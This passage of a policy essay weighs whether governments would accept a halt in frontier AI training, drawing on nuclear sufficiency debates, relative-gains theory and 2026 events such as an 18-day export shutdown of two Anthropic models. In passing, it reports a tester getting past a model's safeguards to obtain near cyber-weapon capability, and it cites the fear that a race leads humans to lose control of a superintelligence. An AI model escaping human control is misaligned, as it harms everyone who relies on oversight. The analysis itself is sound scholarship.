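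The dispute is still in the courts because Hegseth used two different laws. The San Francisco ruling struck down one designation and blocked President Trump's ban on Anthropic across the government. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, and a week later 17 former officials supported the request (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). They included Jake Sullivan, who had once wanted the largest possible lead in chips. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

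The Pentagon preferred a slightly weaker model to Claude, which came with its supplier's restrictions. For a proposed halt, this attitude to restrictions may matter more than the Pentagon's attitude to Claude. A treaty would also impose restrictions, and inspectors from a rival state would be much less welcome than Anthropic. Some of the resistance to a halt that people attribute to the pursuit of advantage may be a refusal to let anyone else set limits.

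### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

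The official reason was a security flaw. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards and obtained something close to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. According to a letter from five senators (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026), the government let a defined group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls completely on 30 June, 18 days after the order.

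A government that wants the largest possible lead has an obvious reason to keep foreigners from using its best models. But this order did little to a rival that relied on downloads, because Chinese open-weight models kept working. It may have interrupted distillation, since nobody can collect outputs from a model that is switched off. American users also lost both models for those 18 days, which probably narrowed the lead of any American organisation that had depended on them.

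The government therefore accepted a brief loss of capability at home to keep a dangerous capability out of foreign hands, or at least said it did. Hegseth, whose department was supposed to have the latest models within 30 days, celebrated the order. His department lost nothing by it, having already excluded Anthropic, but he can hardly have thought that the country needed its newest models at every moment.

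The government's reasons for relenting are less clear, because the negotiations were private. Rozenshtein had expected both sides to settle quickly, because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. The senators similarly complained that customers and allies would turn to Chinese models if Washington could cut off American ones without warning. They wrote that the share price of one blacklisted Chinese laboratory roughly doubled after the order. These are mostly commercial worries, although the senators treated market share as part of the national lead. The episode shows that an American government can stop the use of a frontier model within hours, but it is not evidence that one would forgo training for years.

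### Where good enough seems to be enough

US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, has a stronger reason than most to want a better model than its opponents have. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, wants the strongest models, but he is building systems that let operators swap one model for another. He told Axios that the options would include "an open-source made-in-China model" if operators wanted it, and that they were "very well set for what they need right now".

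This sounds like absolute sufficiency, which is surprising from a military command, but the timing may explain it. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* appeared while the White House was still negotiating over Mythos Preview and only some agencies could use it. An officer who is waiting for a model has little reason to announce that his command is in trouble without it. A command that is ready to use a Chinese model may also still care about quality. The best tool for a job will sometimes be Chinese, and being able to switch models makes it easier to keep up with the frontier.

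China's armed forces seem more content with public models. The procurement documents that Cheung and Lau studied show military buyers asking for systems built on DeepSeek. But a tender lists what a unit wants to install, not what it would pay for something better, and some buyers may have picked DeepSeek because it was famous.

The buyers also had little choice. A Chinese intelligence unit can't sensibly send its secrets to an American company's servers, and the leading American developers do not publish their models' weights. Its realistic options were Chinese models, of which DeepSeek's were among the best. Its choice of DeepSeek therefore doesn't show whether it was satisfied with the model or wanted a better one. Showing that it was satisfied would require evidence that it turned down a better model it could have used safely, or refused to pay extra for one.

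Doubts about AI within the Chinese military are also easy to mistake for satisfaction with today's models. Writers in the military's own newspaper have argued that AI should assist commanders and not replace them, and Recorded Future thought that Chinese intelligence was probably worried about being fooled by AI-made fakes. A general who distrusts today's models may spend less on them, but this distrust means that the models fall short of *t*, at least for command decisions. A more reliable model might win the general over, so the distrust may even be a reason to keep training.

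A better argument that China could be content with less than the best AI is its emphasis on AI in machines, which Chan described to Congress. A drone that has to recognise a truck needs a small model that runs on a cheap chip. Once the model does this reliably, extra money is probably better spent on more drones than on a better model. If Beijing expects to win by fielding more machines, it may settle for AI that is good enough and put its effort into factories.

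This argument has considerable merit, but it applies to some weapons more than others. The enemy can camouflage the trucks or jam the drones, which raises *t*, and a drone is no help to a unit trying to break into a network. China's chip shortage also makes it difficult to know whether Beijing prefers small models or uses them because it can't get enough chips. When the H200 became available, Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million of them. Companies have paying customers to serve, so their demand may differ from the army's, but the orders suggest that Chinese industry has less computing power than it wants.

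Middle powers that could buy access to an American frontier model offer a cleaner test of whether governments want the best model or one that is good enough, because a government that picks a weaker domestic model has turned down a stronger one. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a French developer whose models are behind the leading American ones. The difference may not matter for translation or paperwork.

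A government that pays for a domestic model also gets protection from foreign shutdowns like the one in June. A foreign ministry that relied on Fable 5 for routine work would have lost it for 18 days, about 5% of the year, because of a dispute it had no part in. Washington can't switch off a domestic model, but it can't switch off a downloaded Chinese model either, and the Chinese one is free and may well be better. If a government still prefers its own, it probably fears hidden flaws in the Chinese weights or wants to support a local company. It could have either motive and still want an advantage over rivals, and its cyber unit may be asking for an American model.

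## When more stops mattering: the nuclear debate over sufficiency

The best-developed case for absolute sufficiency in military affairs concerns nuclear weapons. According to this argument, once a state can absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker's cities, extra warheads add very little, even if the rival has many more. American governments accepted much of this reasoning in the 1960s but kept building. The nuclear record is therefore evidence about whether sufficiency makes sense and whether states act on it.

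### How much destruction is enough

The American strategist Bernard Brodie made the argument for sufficiency in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), three years before the first Soviet nuclear test. Armed forces had existed chiefly to win wars, he wrote, but their chief purpose would now have to be averting them. If 2,000 bombs were enough to wreck either country's economy, it would matter little that one side had 6,000 and the other 2,000. However, the bombs would have to survive a surprise attack to be used in retaliation.

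Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, put numbers to the idea in a November 1962 memo to President Kennedy. *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan*, by NRDC, an American environmental group that also studies nuclear weapons, reprints the memo. McNamara admitted nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter an attack. He thought it reasonable to assume that the Soviet Union would cease to exist as a national society if it lost 25% of its people and more than two thirds of its industry. He called the ability to inflict such a loss, even after a Soviet first strike, assured destruction.

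Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith worked in the Pentagon office that did such calculations. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on their book *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), they put the standard at 20 to 25% of the population and 50% of industry, and called it a "judgment" that the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. McNamara's table, which NRDC also reprints, gives estimates of the effects of one-megaton warheads on Soviet cities. The column of deaths per extra warhead is calculated from his totals.

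| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Deaths per extra warhead | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million | 11% | 250,000 | 50% |
| 200 | 46 million | 19% | 210,000 | 65% |
| 400 | 68 million | 28% | 110,000 | 74% |
| 800 | 94 million | 39% | 65,000 | 77% |
| 1,200 | 109 million | 45% | 38,000 | 79% |
| 1,600 | 118 million | 49% | 23,000 | 80% |

Enthoven and Smith's figures come from a later calculation and show more damage from smaller attacks. A hundred warheads would kill 37 million people and destroy 59% of industry, and 200 would kill 21% of the population and destroy 72% of industry.

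The returns diminish because the attacker runs out of large cities. McNamara noted that beyond about 850 warheads, each additional one would fall on a town of fewer than 20,000 people. He thought returns began to fall off sharply at 400. This is plainly right for industry, since the next 1,200 warheads destroy only another 6%. But 1,600 warheads kill 50 million more people than 400 do, so the curve alone cannot determine how many are enough. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, set the number far lower. He wrote in 1969 that real political leaders would regard even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as a catastrophic blunder, and ten bombs on ten cities as a disaster beyond history.

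An opponent can also raise the number of warheads required. In a second version of McNamara's table, the Soviet Union has built fallout shelters across the country, so 400 warheads kill 21% of the population instead of 28%, and killing 28% would take nearly 700. Missile defence raises the requirement too, because more warheads must be launched for the same number to arrive. But responding to a missile defence could be much cheaper than building one. In 1966 the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* put the cost of a very extensive Soviet missile defence at the equivalent of $25 billion over five years. The US could keep its retaliation adequate for about $3.4 billion, roughly a seventh as much, by putting new missiles on 31 submarines and fitting its land-based missiles with devices to get past the defence.

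Richard Nixon gave the doctrine its name at a press conference in January 1969, when he said he preferred "sufficiency" to either superiority or parity. The formal criteria his administration adopted that June were less absolute than the word suggests. One was that the Soviet Union should not be able to cause significantly more deaths and industrial damage in the United States than it would suffer itself, which is a relative standard. Three years later, in the SALT I agreement, Nixon accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union had. According to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*, the United States could have 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and 710 submarine-launched missiles, against 1,618 and 950 for the Soviets. Even then, he accepted inferiority only in part, because the United States led in long-range bombers and the agreement limited neither bombers nor the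 number of warheads on each missile.

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the theory its best-known form in his 1979 article "Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter". In an ordinary war, an army that defeats the enemy's army also protects its own cities, but a nuclear state can win every exchange and still lose its cities to the enemy's remaining weapons. More warheads don't protect a state unless they can disarm the enemy completely, so Jervis expected the outcome of a crisis to depend on which side cared more and would run greater risks.

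### Whether the larger arsenal prevails

Kroenig, another political scientist, accepts that nuclear crises are contests of resolve but thinks that nuclear superiority affects resolve. On the blog Duck of Minerva, he explains that a state with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of one.

A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let *v* be the value a state puts on winning the crisis and *C* the cost to it of a nuclear war. If it stands firm, war comes with probability *p*, and otherwise the other side gives way. Standing firm is worthwhile as long as (1 − *p*)*v* is greater than *pC*, so the highest risk the state will accept is:

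*p* = *v* / (*v* + *C*)

If cost is the percentage of the population killed and McNamara's curve applies to both countries, a superior side facing 400 warheads has a cost of 28 and an inferior side facing 800 has a cost of 39. If each values the prize at 2, the superior side will accept a 6.7% risk of war and the inferior side 4.9%, so the inferior side backs down first. But the inferior side will accept as much risk as its opponent if it values the prize about 40% more, and a state defending its own territory could easily do so. On Jervis's view the two costs are effectively the same, because no leader would see much difference between losing 28% of the population and losing 39%.

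Kroenig tested his theory in a 2013 article. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) seemed to contradict it.

| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 52 nuclear crisis dyads (a state paired with its opponent in a crisis) | More than 200 military threats, 1918–2001 |
| Comparison | Larger and smaller nuclear arsenals | States with and without nuclear weapons |
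| Outcome measured | Whether a state achieved its basic goals in the crisis | Whether a threat made its target comply |
| Result | Superior states more likely to win | Nuclear states no more likely to succeed |

In a later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, Kroenig studies 52 such dyads and estimates that superior states are over ten times more likely than inferior ones to achieve their basic goals. However, the sample is smaller than it looks, because each dispute appears twice, once from each side, and one side's victory is usually the other's defeat. *Survivability Not Superiority*, a critique, therefore counts the 2013 data as 26 disputes. The superior state in many of them was the United States, which had other advantages.

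Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers studied different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann studied compellence, which means forcing an opponent to do something, such as give up territory. They argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for this because they are useless for conquest and using them as punishment would have serious consequences for the user, but they accept that the weapons may still deter. In Kroenig's data, a state can count as achieving its goals in a crisis if it merely keeps what it has, even though it has compelled nobody. Sechser and Fuhrmann also mainly compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't, so their result provides little evidence about whether 2,000 warheads are better than 1,000.

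A harder problem is that states choose which crises to enter. According to *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, a state with a vastly smaller arsenal will usually give in before a crisis begins, unless giving in would threaten its existence. Between such unequal arsenals, the cases that become crises therefore involve unusually determined weak states, and superiority gives no advantage. It is associated with victory when arsenals are similar in size. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, likewise argue that where states had a chance to back out, those that remain are so well matched that nobody can predict the winner. Crisis data could therefore miss the largest benefit of superiority, which would be the concessions states make before a crisis begins.

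The same problem affects Sechser and Fuhrmann's results. They found that conventional military strength did not help threats succeed either. In reply to Kroenig's criticism, they said that bargaining theory predicts this. A commentator on Duck of Minerva agreed about the theory but thought they had missed what it implied for their nuclear finding, which is that if strong armies are useful despite a null result, nuclear weapons may be too.

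*Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* found that nuclear-armed opponents of a superior state were no less likely to start crises with it. This counts against the idea of quiet concessions, because if the weaker side usually gave way in advance, it should have started fewer crises. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, describes the statistical results as conflicting. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) goes further, calling the theory behind superiority incoherent and its historical evidence selective. The evidence does not rule out a modest advantage, but it gives little support to the belief that superiority justifies almost any sacrifice.

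### Building past the flat part

In his 1967 "Mutual Deterrence" speech, McNamara said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons and that 400 delivered weapons would be sufficient. The government stopped at 1,000 Minuteman missiles. According to a Kennedy-era comment published by the Office of the Historian, a force larger than 1,200 would have "little extra usable military power". But the United States then began putting several independently aimed warheads (MIRVs) on each missile, and officials expected its total to double from about 4,000 warheads to 8,000 by 1976. The Soviet Union also put MIRVs on its missiles in the 1970s, and *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes the massive American build-up that followed.

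Part of the explanation is that the weapons had a second task, which was to limit damage to the United States. McNamara had told Kennedy that once the country had assured destruction, only this second task could justify further increases. Limiting damage means destroying the enemy's missiles before launch or shooting them down. *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 2026) explains that the result of attacking weapons depends on how two arsenals interact, whereas the result of attacking cities and factories depends on the attacker's arsenal, because those targets stay where they are.

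One side's attempt to limit damage also threatens the other side's sufficiency. In a 1966 memorandum, McNamara imagined a very cautious Soviet planner who assumes that the Americans strike first. Even with new multiple-warhead missiles, the planner might calculate that the surviving Soviet missiles would kill less than 10% of Americans. By that estimate, the Soviet Union still lacked a sufficient force, whatever Washington thought, and had good reason to build more. McNamara saw this, and he rejected a programme to keep American deaths very low against any Soviet response because it would be very expensive and probably infeasible.

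The United States had another reason to add nuclear forces because it had promised to defend Western Europe. A threat to destroy Moscow over an attack on West Germany became harder to believe once the Soviets could destroy New York in return, and planners wanted extra forces to make the promise more credible. Negotiators also wanted them as something to trade. SALT I left both sides free to add warheads.

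The military services and their supporters in Congress pressed for more weapons, and no president wanted to seem to have fallen behind. But President Johnson also needed money for his social programmes. *The Great Society and the Politics of Assured Destruction, 1963–1966* describes assured destruction partly as McNamara's way of reconciling the emphasis on superiority with a limit on military spending. The strategy wrongly assumed that the Soviets would not try to reach parity.

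These motives show that a government can have enough warheads for one task and keep building more for others, but they are not evidence that the extra warheads improved retaliation.

### Which AI uses resemble retaliation

Retaliation needs no parity because the task is to destroy cities, and a city does not become harder to destroy when its government builds more missiles. Three conditions made this work:

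- The targets could not move or improve much.
- A missile hidden in a submarine stayed useful for decades.
- The opponent's countermeasures cost more than the response to them.

Filling in supply forms meets all three conditions because no adversary is working against it. Cyber retaliation fails the second condition, even though it looks closer to the nuclear case. A state might calculate that shutting down a rival's power grid would be punishment enough, but it may lose its access to the grid with the next software update. Detecting forged documents fails the third condition if forgery gets cheaper faster than checking does.

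For some dangerous uses, a certain level of capability is enough. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon worries that advanced AI will help individuals and small groups build biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Someone seeking such a weapon needs only a model good enough to help. Absolute sufficiency is dangerous here because an open-weight model that reached that level would make this help available to everyone at once.

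Nuclear weapons may matter more to AI policy as protection for states that fall behind than as an analogy. Fearon argues that even a state with massive economic and conventional military advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. If he is right, a nuclear power that falls behind in AI may lose secrets, networks and influence, but it keeps its protection against conquest as long as its arsenal survives. France or China could therefore accept inferior models more easily than a state without nuclear weapons could.

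### Whether an AI lead could undo nuclear sufficiency

A retaliatory force is safe if an enemy can't find its submarines and mobile launchers, cut its leaders off from their forces, or shoot down the missiles it launches. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the fear that very advanced AI could locate the submarines and launchers or help build an impenetrable missile defence. They also think AI could create new threats to command and control through cyberattacks, perhaps without the victim's knowledge.

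Fearon thinks a reliable disarming strike will remain out of reach. The task is enormously complex, the attacker cannot rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender has many cheap responses, including decoys, random movements, other means of delivery, and computers with no outside connection. Some responses need no technology, such as the sealed letters from the prime minister that British missile submarines carry so their captains have instructions even if London is destroyed.

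McNamara's table helps Fearon's case because it shows that the first warheads to arrive kill the most people. An attacker facing 2,200 warheads would have to stop 82% of them to keep the number that arrive below 400, but 99.5% to keep it to about ten. Now suppose that AI gives the attacker a 95% chance of sinking each of ten submarines before it can fire. If the chances are independent, the attacker has a 60% chance of sinking all ten and a 40% chance that at least one survives with dozens of warheads. Few leaders would risk their cities on those odds, especially when the 95% comes from a system that nobody has tried in war.

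The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. A new kind of sensor that could detect submarines, or a flaw in their shared software, would expose the whole fleet at once. The attacker's chance of complete success would then be closer to 95% than 60%. Smaller arsenals are also much more vulnerable. Against three submarines at sea, the attacker would have an 86% chance of complete success even if the losses were independent.

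Some people expect the advantage to be far more general. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys the claim that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will gain a decisive strategic advantage. In this argument, AI first takes over AI research, so the leader's progress accelerates until nobody can catch up. The leader's AI then designs and produces new weapons, missile defences and cyberattacks, perhaps including ones that disable retaliation. Finally, the leader uses these to neutralise its rivals while suffering little damage itself, or threatens to. The paper traces versions of this view to the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive even against nuclear deterrents, and to Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare a sole possessor of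 superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has written that a temporary lead might become durable.

Accelerating progress does not by itself make a lead permanent. Suppose two states' capabilities both double every six months and one state is six months behind. In a year, the leader goes from 100 to 400 and the follower from 50 to 200. The gap has quadrupled, but the follower still reaches every level six months after the leader. To make the lead permanent, the leader must either advance faster from a given level than the follower later does, or use those six months to stop the follower. Espionage could also shorten the lead, as some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues have argued.

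Six months is very little time to build and deploy thousands of interceptors or a network of ocean sensors. Sceptics, including Fearon, point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. Those who expect a decisive advantage reply that AI will automate the factories too, and Aschenbrenner imagines robots turning out thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Such a factory would reverse the seven-to-one cost advantage that protected retaliation in McNamara's day. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how fast AI can change physical production, and experience with language models so far offers little guidance on that. An attack on command systems needs no factories and is the most likely way to succeed within a short window, but it is also the one that isolated computers and sealed orders can do most to block.

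The claim also assumes that the leader can control what it builds. Rendall and colleagues think a race makes it more likely that humans will lose control of a superintelligence, in which case the winning state would have no advantage to use.

Even a false belief that a disarming strike is possible could be dangerous. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, and that fear of a rival's coming breakthrough could lead a state to attack first. Miles Brundage gives a similar warning there and blames the speed of the race. Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long period in which nobody knows what the other side has, so she would prefer fast, open progress. A model's ability to find submarines can't be counted the way warheads and missiles can, and Rendall and colleagues expect rivals to reach different conclusions about who is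 ahead.

A state that fears for its deterrent can respond without training a frontier model. It can put more submarines to sea, build decoys and mobile launchers, or add warheads, much as McNamara did when he expected Soviet missile defences. It can also make retaliation quicker and more automatic. Rendall and colleagues suggest that weaker states that are losing ground may find automated launch decisions attractive, citing the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. A nuclear power that accepts being behind in AI could therefore still become more dangerous because of it.

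## How a halt would change relative position

A state may refuse an agreement that would leave it with a weaker model than its rival's, even if it could tolerate having a weaker model. Since the 1980s, scholars of international relations have debated when states reject beneficial agreements because their partners would gain more. They mostly considered trade and alliances, but the same reasoning applies to a halt in frontier training, where it has different implications for a leader and a follower.

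### The weight on rank

The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, published in 1988, that states care a great deal about rank. He was defending the realists, who hold that states must watch each other's strength because no higher authority protects them, against liberal institutionalists, who think international institutions can still help states cooperate. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, examines the formula Grieco proposed for a state's utility, which is the value it puts on an outcome:

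*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

*V* is the state's own gain from an agreement, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* is the weight the state gives to the difference. *V* and *k* had different meanings in the formulas for tasks and contests. An agreement that yields 3 to the first state and 5 to the second is worth 3 − 2*k* to the first state. It signs if *k* is 1 and refuses if *k* exceeds 1.5, even though it would gain 3 from the agreement. The second state values the agreement at 5 + 2*k* and signs whatever its *k*.

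Grieco also wrote that a state will decline an agreement if it believes its partner gains more, but Lieshout points out that the formula allows some such agreements. If a state gets 25, its partner gets 60 and *k* is 0.7, the agreement is still worth 0.5 to the first state, so it signs. Anyone who calls an agreement unacceptable because of rank is therefore making a claim about the size of *k*, which nobody has measured for AI.

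If the two states have the same *k*, the rank terms cancel when their utilities are added, and the total is *V* + *W*. In the first example, the second state could give the first 1 unit, so that each gained 4, and the first state would then sign at any *k*. Concern for rank therefore blocks a worthwhile agreement only when the states can't redistribute the gains. A lead in AI is hard to redistribute, but states can readily transfer chips and money.

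Lieshout's other objection is that Grieco ignores the status quo. A state facing certain destruction by a common enemy will join an ally that gains far more from the alliance, because the alternative is much worse. States should measure gains and losses against what would happen without the agreement. For a halt, the comparison is with the race both sides would otherwise run, which may change who is ahead.

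### Other states and the cost of force

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal 1991), rank has a strong effect between two states and a much weaker one among more. As a simplified example, suppose a state compares its gain with the average gain of all the others. With one partner, it compares its gain of 3 with the partner's 5. If eight more states take no part and gain nothing, the average for the others drops to about 0.6, so the first state improves its relative position and signs at any *k*.

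In a published exchange (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*), Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal answered with a further proof that the effect shrinks as states are added. But frontier AI is close to the two-state case, and Snidal accepted that rank may still shape cooperation when a few states matter most. Other states would make little difference if American officials gave China nine tenths of the weight in their comparison and everyone else one tenth. The officials would then compare 3 with 4.5 and refuse once *k* exceeded 2.

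Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern for relative position to the constraints they face rather than to fixed preferences. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) concludes from Powell's work that how much a state cares about relative gains should be explained rather than assumed. How much states would lose by fighting is a large part of the explanation. According to the summary on the website E-IR, the prospects for cooperation are bleak when states would lose little in a war, and cooperation becomes feasible when they would lose enough to be deterred from fighting.

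Suppose two states equally share something worth 100, and an agreement would raise one state's chance of winning a war from 50% to 55%. If that state fought for the whole, it would win 55 on average, minus its losses from the war. With losses of 10, it would end up with 45, less than the 50 it already has, so its advantage would not harm the other state. With losses of 2, it would end up with 53 and might attack.

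Using a lead in AI is far riskier for some purposes than for others. Breaking into a foreign ministry's network is inexpensive and low-risk, and states do it in peacetime, so an intelligence agency has good reason to give rank a high weight, *k*, when valuing AI for espionage. Invading a nuclear power could lead to the destruction of the attacker's cities, however capable its AI models are. A government that applied the agency's *k* to every military use of AI would overestimate what it loses by falling behind.

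### One state stops alone

Suppose the leader's best model scores 110, while its rival's best model and the best public model both score 100. If the leader halts alone and the rival continues to 120, the leader goes from 10 points ahead to 10 points behind. Its chance of winning falls from 87% to 15% in a steep contest (*m* = 20 in the ratio form) and from 52% to 48% in a flat one (*m* = 1). Apart from any money saved, *V* is zero and *W* is 20, so the halt is worth −20*k* to the leader. Any state that cares about rank at all would count this as a loss, and one that cares a lot would need a very large benefit to offset it.

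The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected to proposals for a ban on superintelligence, writing that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*).

In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind takes 12 months to draw level with a leader that has stopped. The follower advances both by its own research and by diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. Diffusion closes about 11% of the gap each month and at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress. As the gap shrinks, the follower has less left to learn from the leader, so it slows down.

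However, Gan took both the six-month and 12-month figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the diffusion rate to them. The model explains how a halted leader could stay ahead for longer than the lag suggests, but it is not evidence that the United States would have a year. Scher and colleagues thought it would have about six months. On either figure, the rival eventually overtakes the United States.

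The United States could lose less ground if Chinese companies published the model at 120. But it could not count on this, because China, as noted earlier, would have a reason to stop publication once it took the lead.

A follower that halted alone would fall further behind as the leader advanced, though it could still download whatever others released. China would lose more than most followers by halting, because its own companies publish the best open-weight models. If they stopped training, China would have to wait for American open-weight models to surpass the ones it already had.

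### Three ways to stop together

The effect of a mutual halt on rank depends on where the agreement sets the limit.

| Design | Leader's model | Rival's model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| Freeze: each state keeps what it has | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| Common ceiling at 110 | 110 | Rises from 100 to 110 | Shrinks to 0 |
| Ceiling at the public level, better models withdrawn | 100 | 100 | 0 at once |

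The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is closest to a freeze, since it forbids new training even far below the frontier and lets each state keep running its existing models. A mutual pause also leaves the capability gap unchanged in Gan's model, although growing chip stocks shorten the time a cheater would need to catch up.

A real freeze might not hold the gap at exactly 10. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that a limit on training computation does not stop all progress, because developers still find better data and algorithms. Such a limit would favour whichever side gets more out of the same computation. Chinese developers have had to become good at this, so a cap on computation alone might slowly help China. Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better data and algorithms, which would reduce the effect if the ban worked.

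A freeze also makes theft more valuable. A stolen frontier model is out of date within months during a race, but under a freeze, a rival that copied the model at 110 would stay level with the leader for as long as the agreement lasted. If the chance of a successful theft were 5% a year, the leader would have a 23% chance of losing its edge this way within five years.

Under a common ceiling, the rival follows the same path as in a unilateral halt until it reaches 110, where it must stop. In the steep contest, the leader's chance of winning falls from 87% to 50%, rather than to 15%. The leader also keeps some advantage during the months the rival needs to catch up. A ceiling above both states' present models works similarly, since the leader reaches it first and waits, and the follower arrives later if it can. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan uses as a test case, would have the United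 States and China pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts and restart in 2040. If one of them were still below that level in 2035, the terms would have to specify whether it could continue until it got there.

Under the third design, the leader loses some absolute capability as well as its edge. In the agency with the mixed portfolio described earlier, the network section would bear most of the loss. A section with a threshold of 105 would lose everything it had gained from AI.

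The leader could also close the gap immediately by publishing its own model, which would put everyone at 110. A government that cared only about the gap would be indifferent between publishing and withdrawing, since both would bring the gap to zero. A government with tasks that need a model at 105 would much prefer to publish, unless it feared what others might do with the weights.

### What a leader refuses and a follower accepts

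Grieco's formula can show how each side would value the three designs. Let *S* be the benefit each side gets from a halt apart from any change in its models, such as money saved or danger avoided. For simplicity, *S* is in points on the capability scale, and all gains are relative to today's position.

| Design | Value to the leader | Value to the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | *S* | *S* |
| Common ceiling at 110 | *S* − 10*k* | *S* + 10 + 10*k* |
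| Ceiling at the public level | *S* − 10 − 10*k* | *S* + 10*k* |

If *k* is 1.5 for both, the leader accepts a freeze for any positive *S*, but accepts the common ceiling only if *S* is above 15 and withdraws its best model only if *S* is above 25. The follower would accept either ceiling even if *S* were zero. Raising *k* makes the leader more reluctant and the follower more eager. So the wish to be ahead can't make these halts unacceptable to security establishments in general, because it gives the follower a reason to sign even when it makes the leader refuse.

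The gains and losses change if both sides measure them against the outcome they expect without a halt, as Lieshout's objection requires. If both expect the leader to pull 30 points ahead, a freeze at 10 points costs the leader 20 points of expected lead and keeps the follower from falling that much further behind. If both expect the follower to draw level, the freeze protects a lead that the leader would otherwise lose, so the leader should be the one to propose it.

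American views on this differ. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) argues that export controls slow China down but only postpone the day when it has very powerful AI, partly because ten times as much computing power yields much less than ten times the performance. An official who agreed should be fairly open to a freeze and want it soon, while there is still a lead to preserve, whereas one who expected the lead to grow should want to wait.

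A follower that expects to overtake the leader may reject a freeze because it would preserve the leader's advantage. Roussel and colleagues describe one situation in which the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and thinks it will probably win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a small chance to get ahead. They find that the pressure to race is greatest when the two are nearly level. This fits the contest function, which is steepest at parity, and suggests that a halt gets harder to negotiate as the gap closes.

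### When both could prefer a halt

If two states care only about the gap between them, no change of known size can please both. Widening the leader's advantage from 10 to 15 pleases the leader and displeases the follower, and narrowing it to 5 does the reverse. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* makes a similar argument about any good that two states divide. A better share for one is a worse share for the other, and any benefit they both enjoy afterwards comes from having settled the division. In a halt, the gap is what they divide, and *S* is the benefit both get from settling it.

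But the outcome of a race is uncertain. Suppose a race is equally likely to end with the leader at 140 and the rival at 110, a lead of 30, or with the leader at 120 and the rival at 130, a deficit of 10. The average is a lead of 10, the same lead a freeze would preserve. States that cared only about the average gap would have no preference between the race and the freeze.

Now suppose each state dreads being behind and counts every point of deficit double:

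| | Value of the race | Value of the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | ½ × 30 + ½ × (−20) = 5 | 10 |
| Follower | ½ × (−60) + ½ × 10 = −25 | −20 |

Each state prefers the freeze by 5 points, although all it gains is certainty about its rank. The follower accepts being permanently 10 behind because it fears being 30 behind more than it wants to be 10 ahead.

The result depends on what the states are averse to. If each wants the best chance of winning a contest, uncertainty can't make both prefer the freeze, because their chances always add up to 100%. With *m* at 20, the leader would prefer the freeze, which gives it an 87% chance of winning, compared with 58% on average in the race. The follower would prefer the race, which raises its chance from 13% to an average of 42%.

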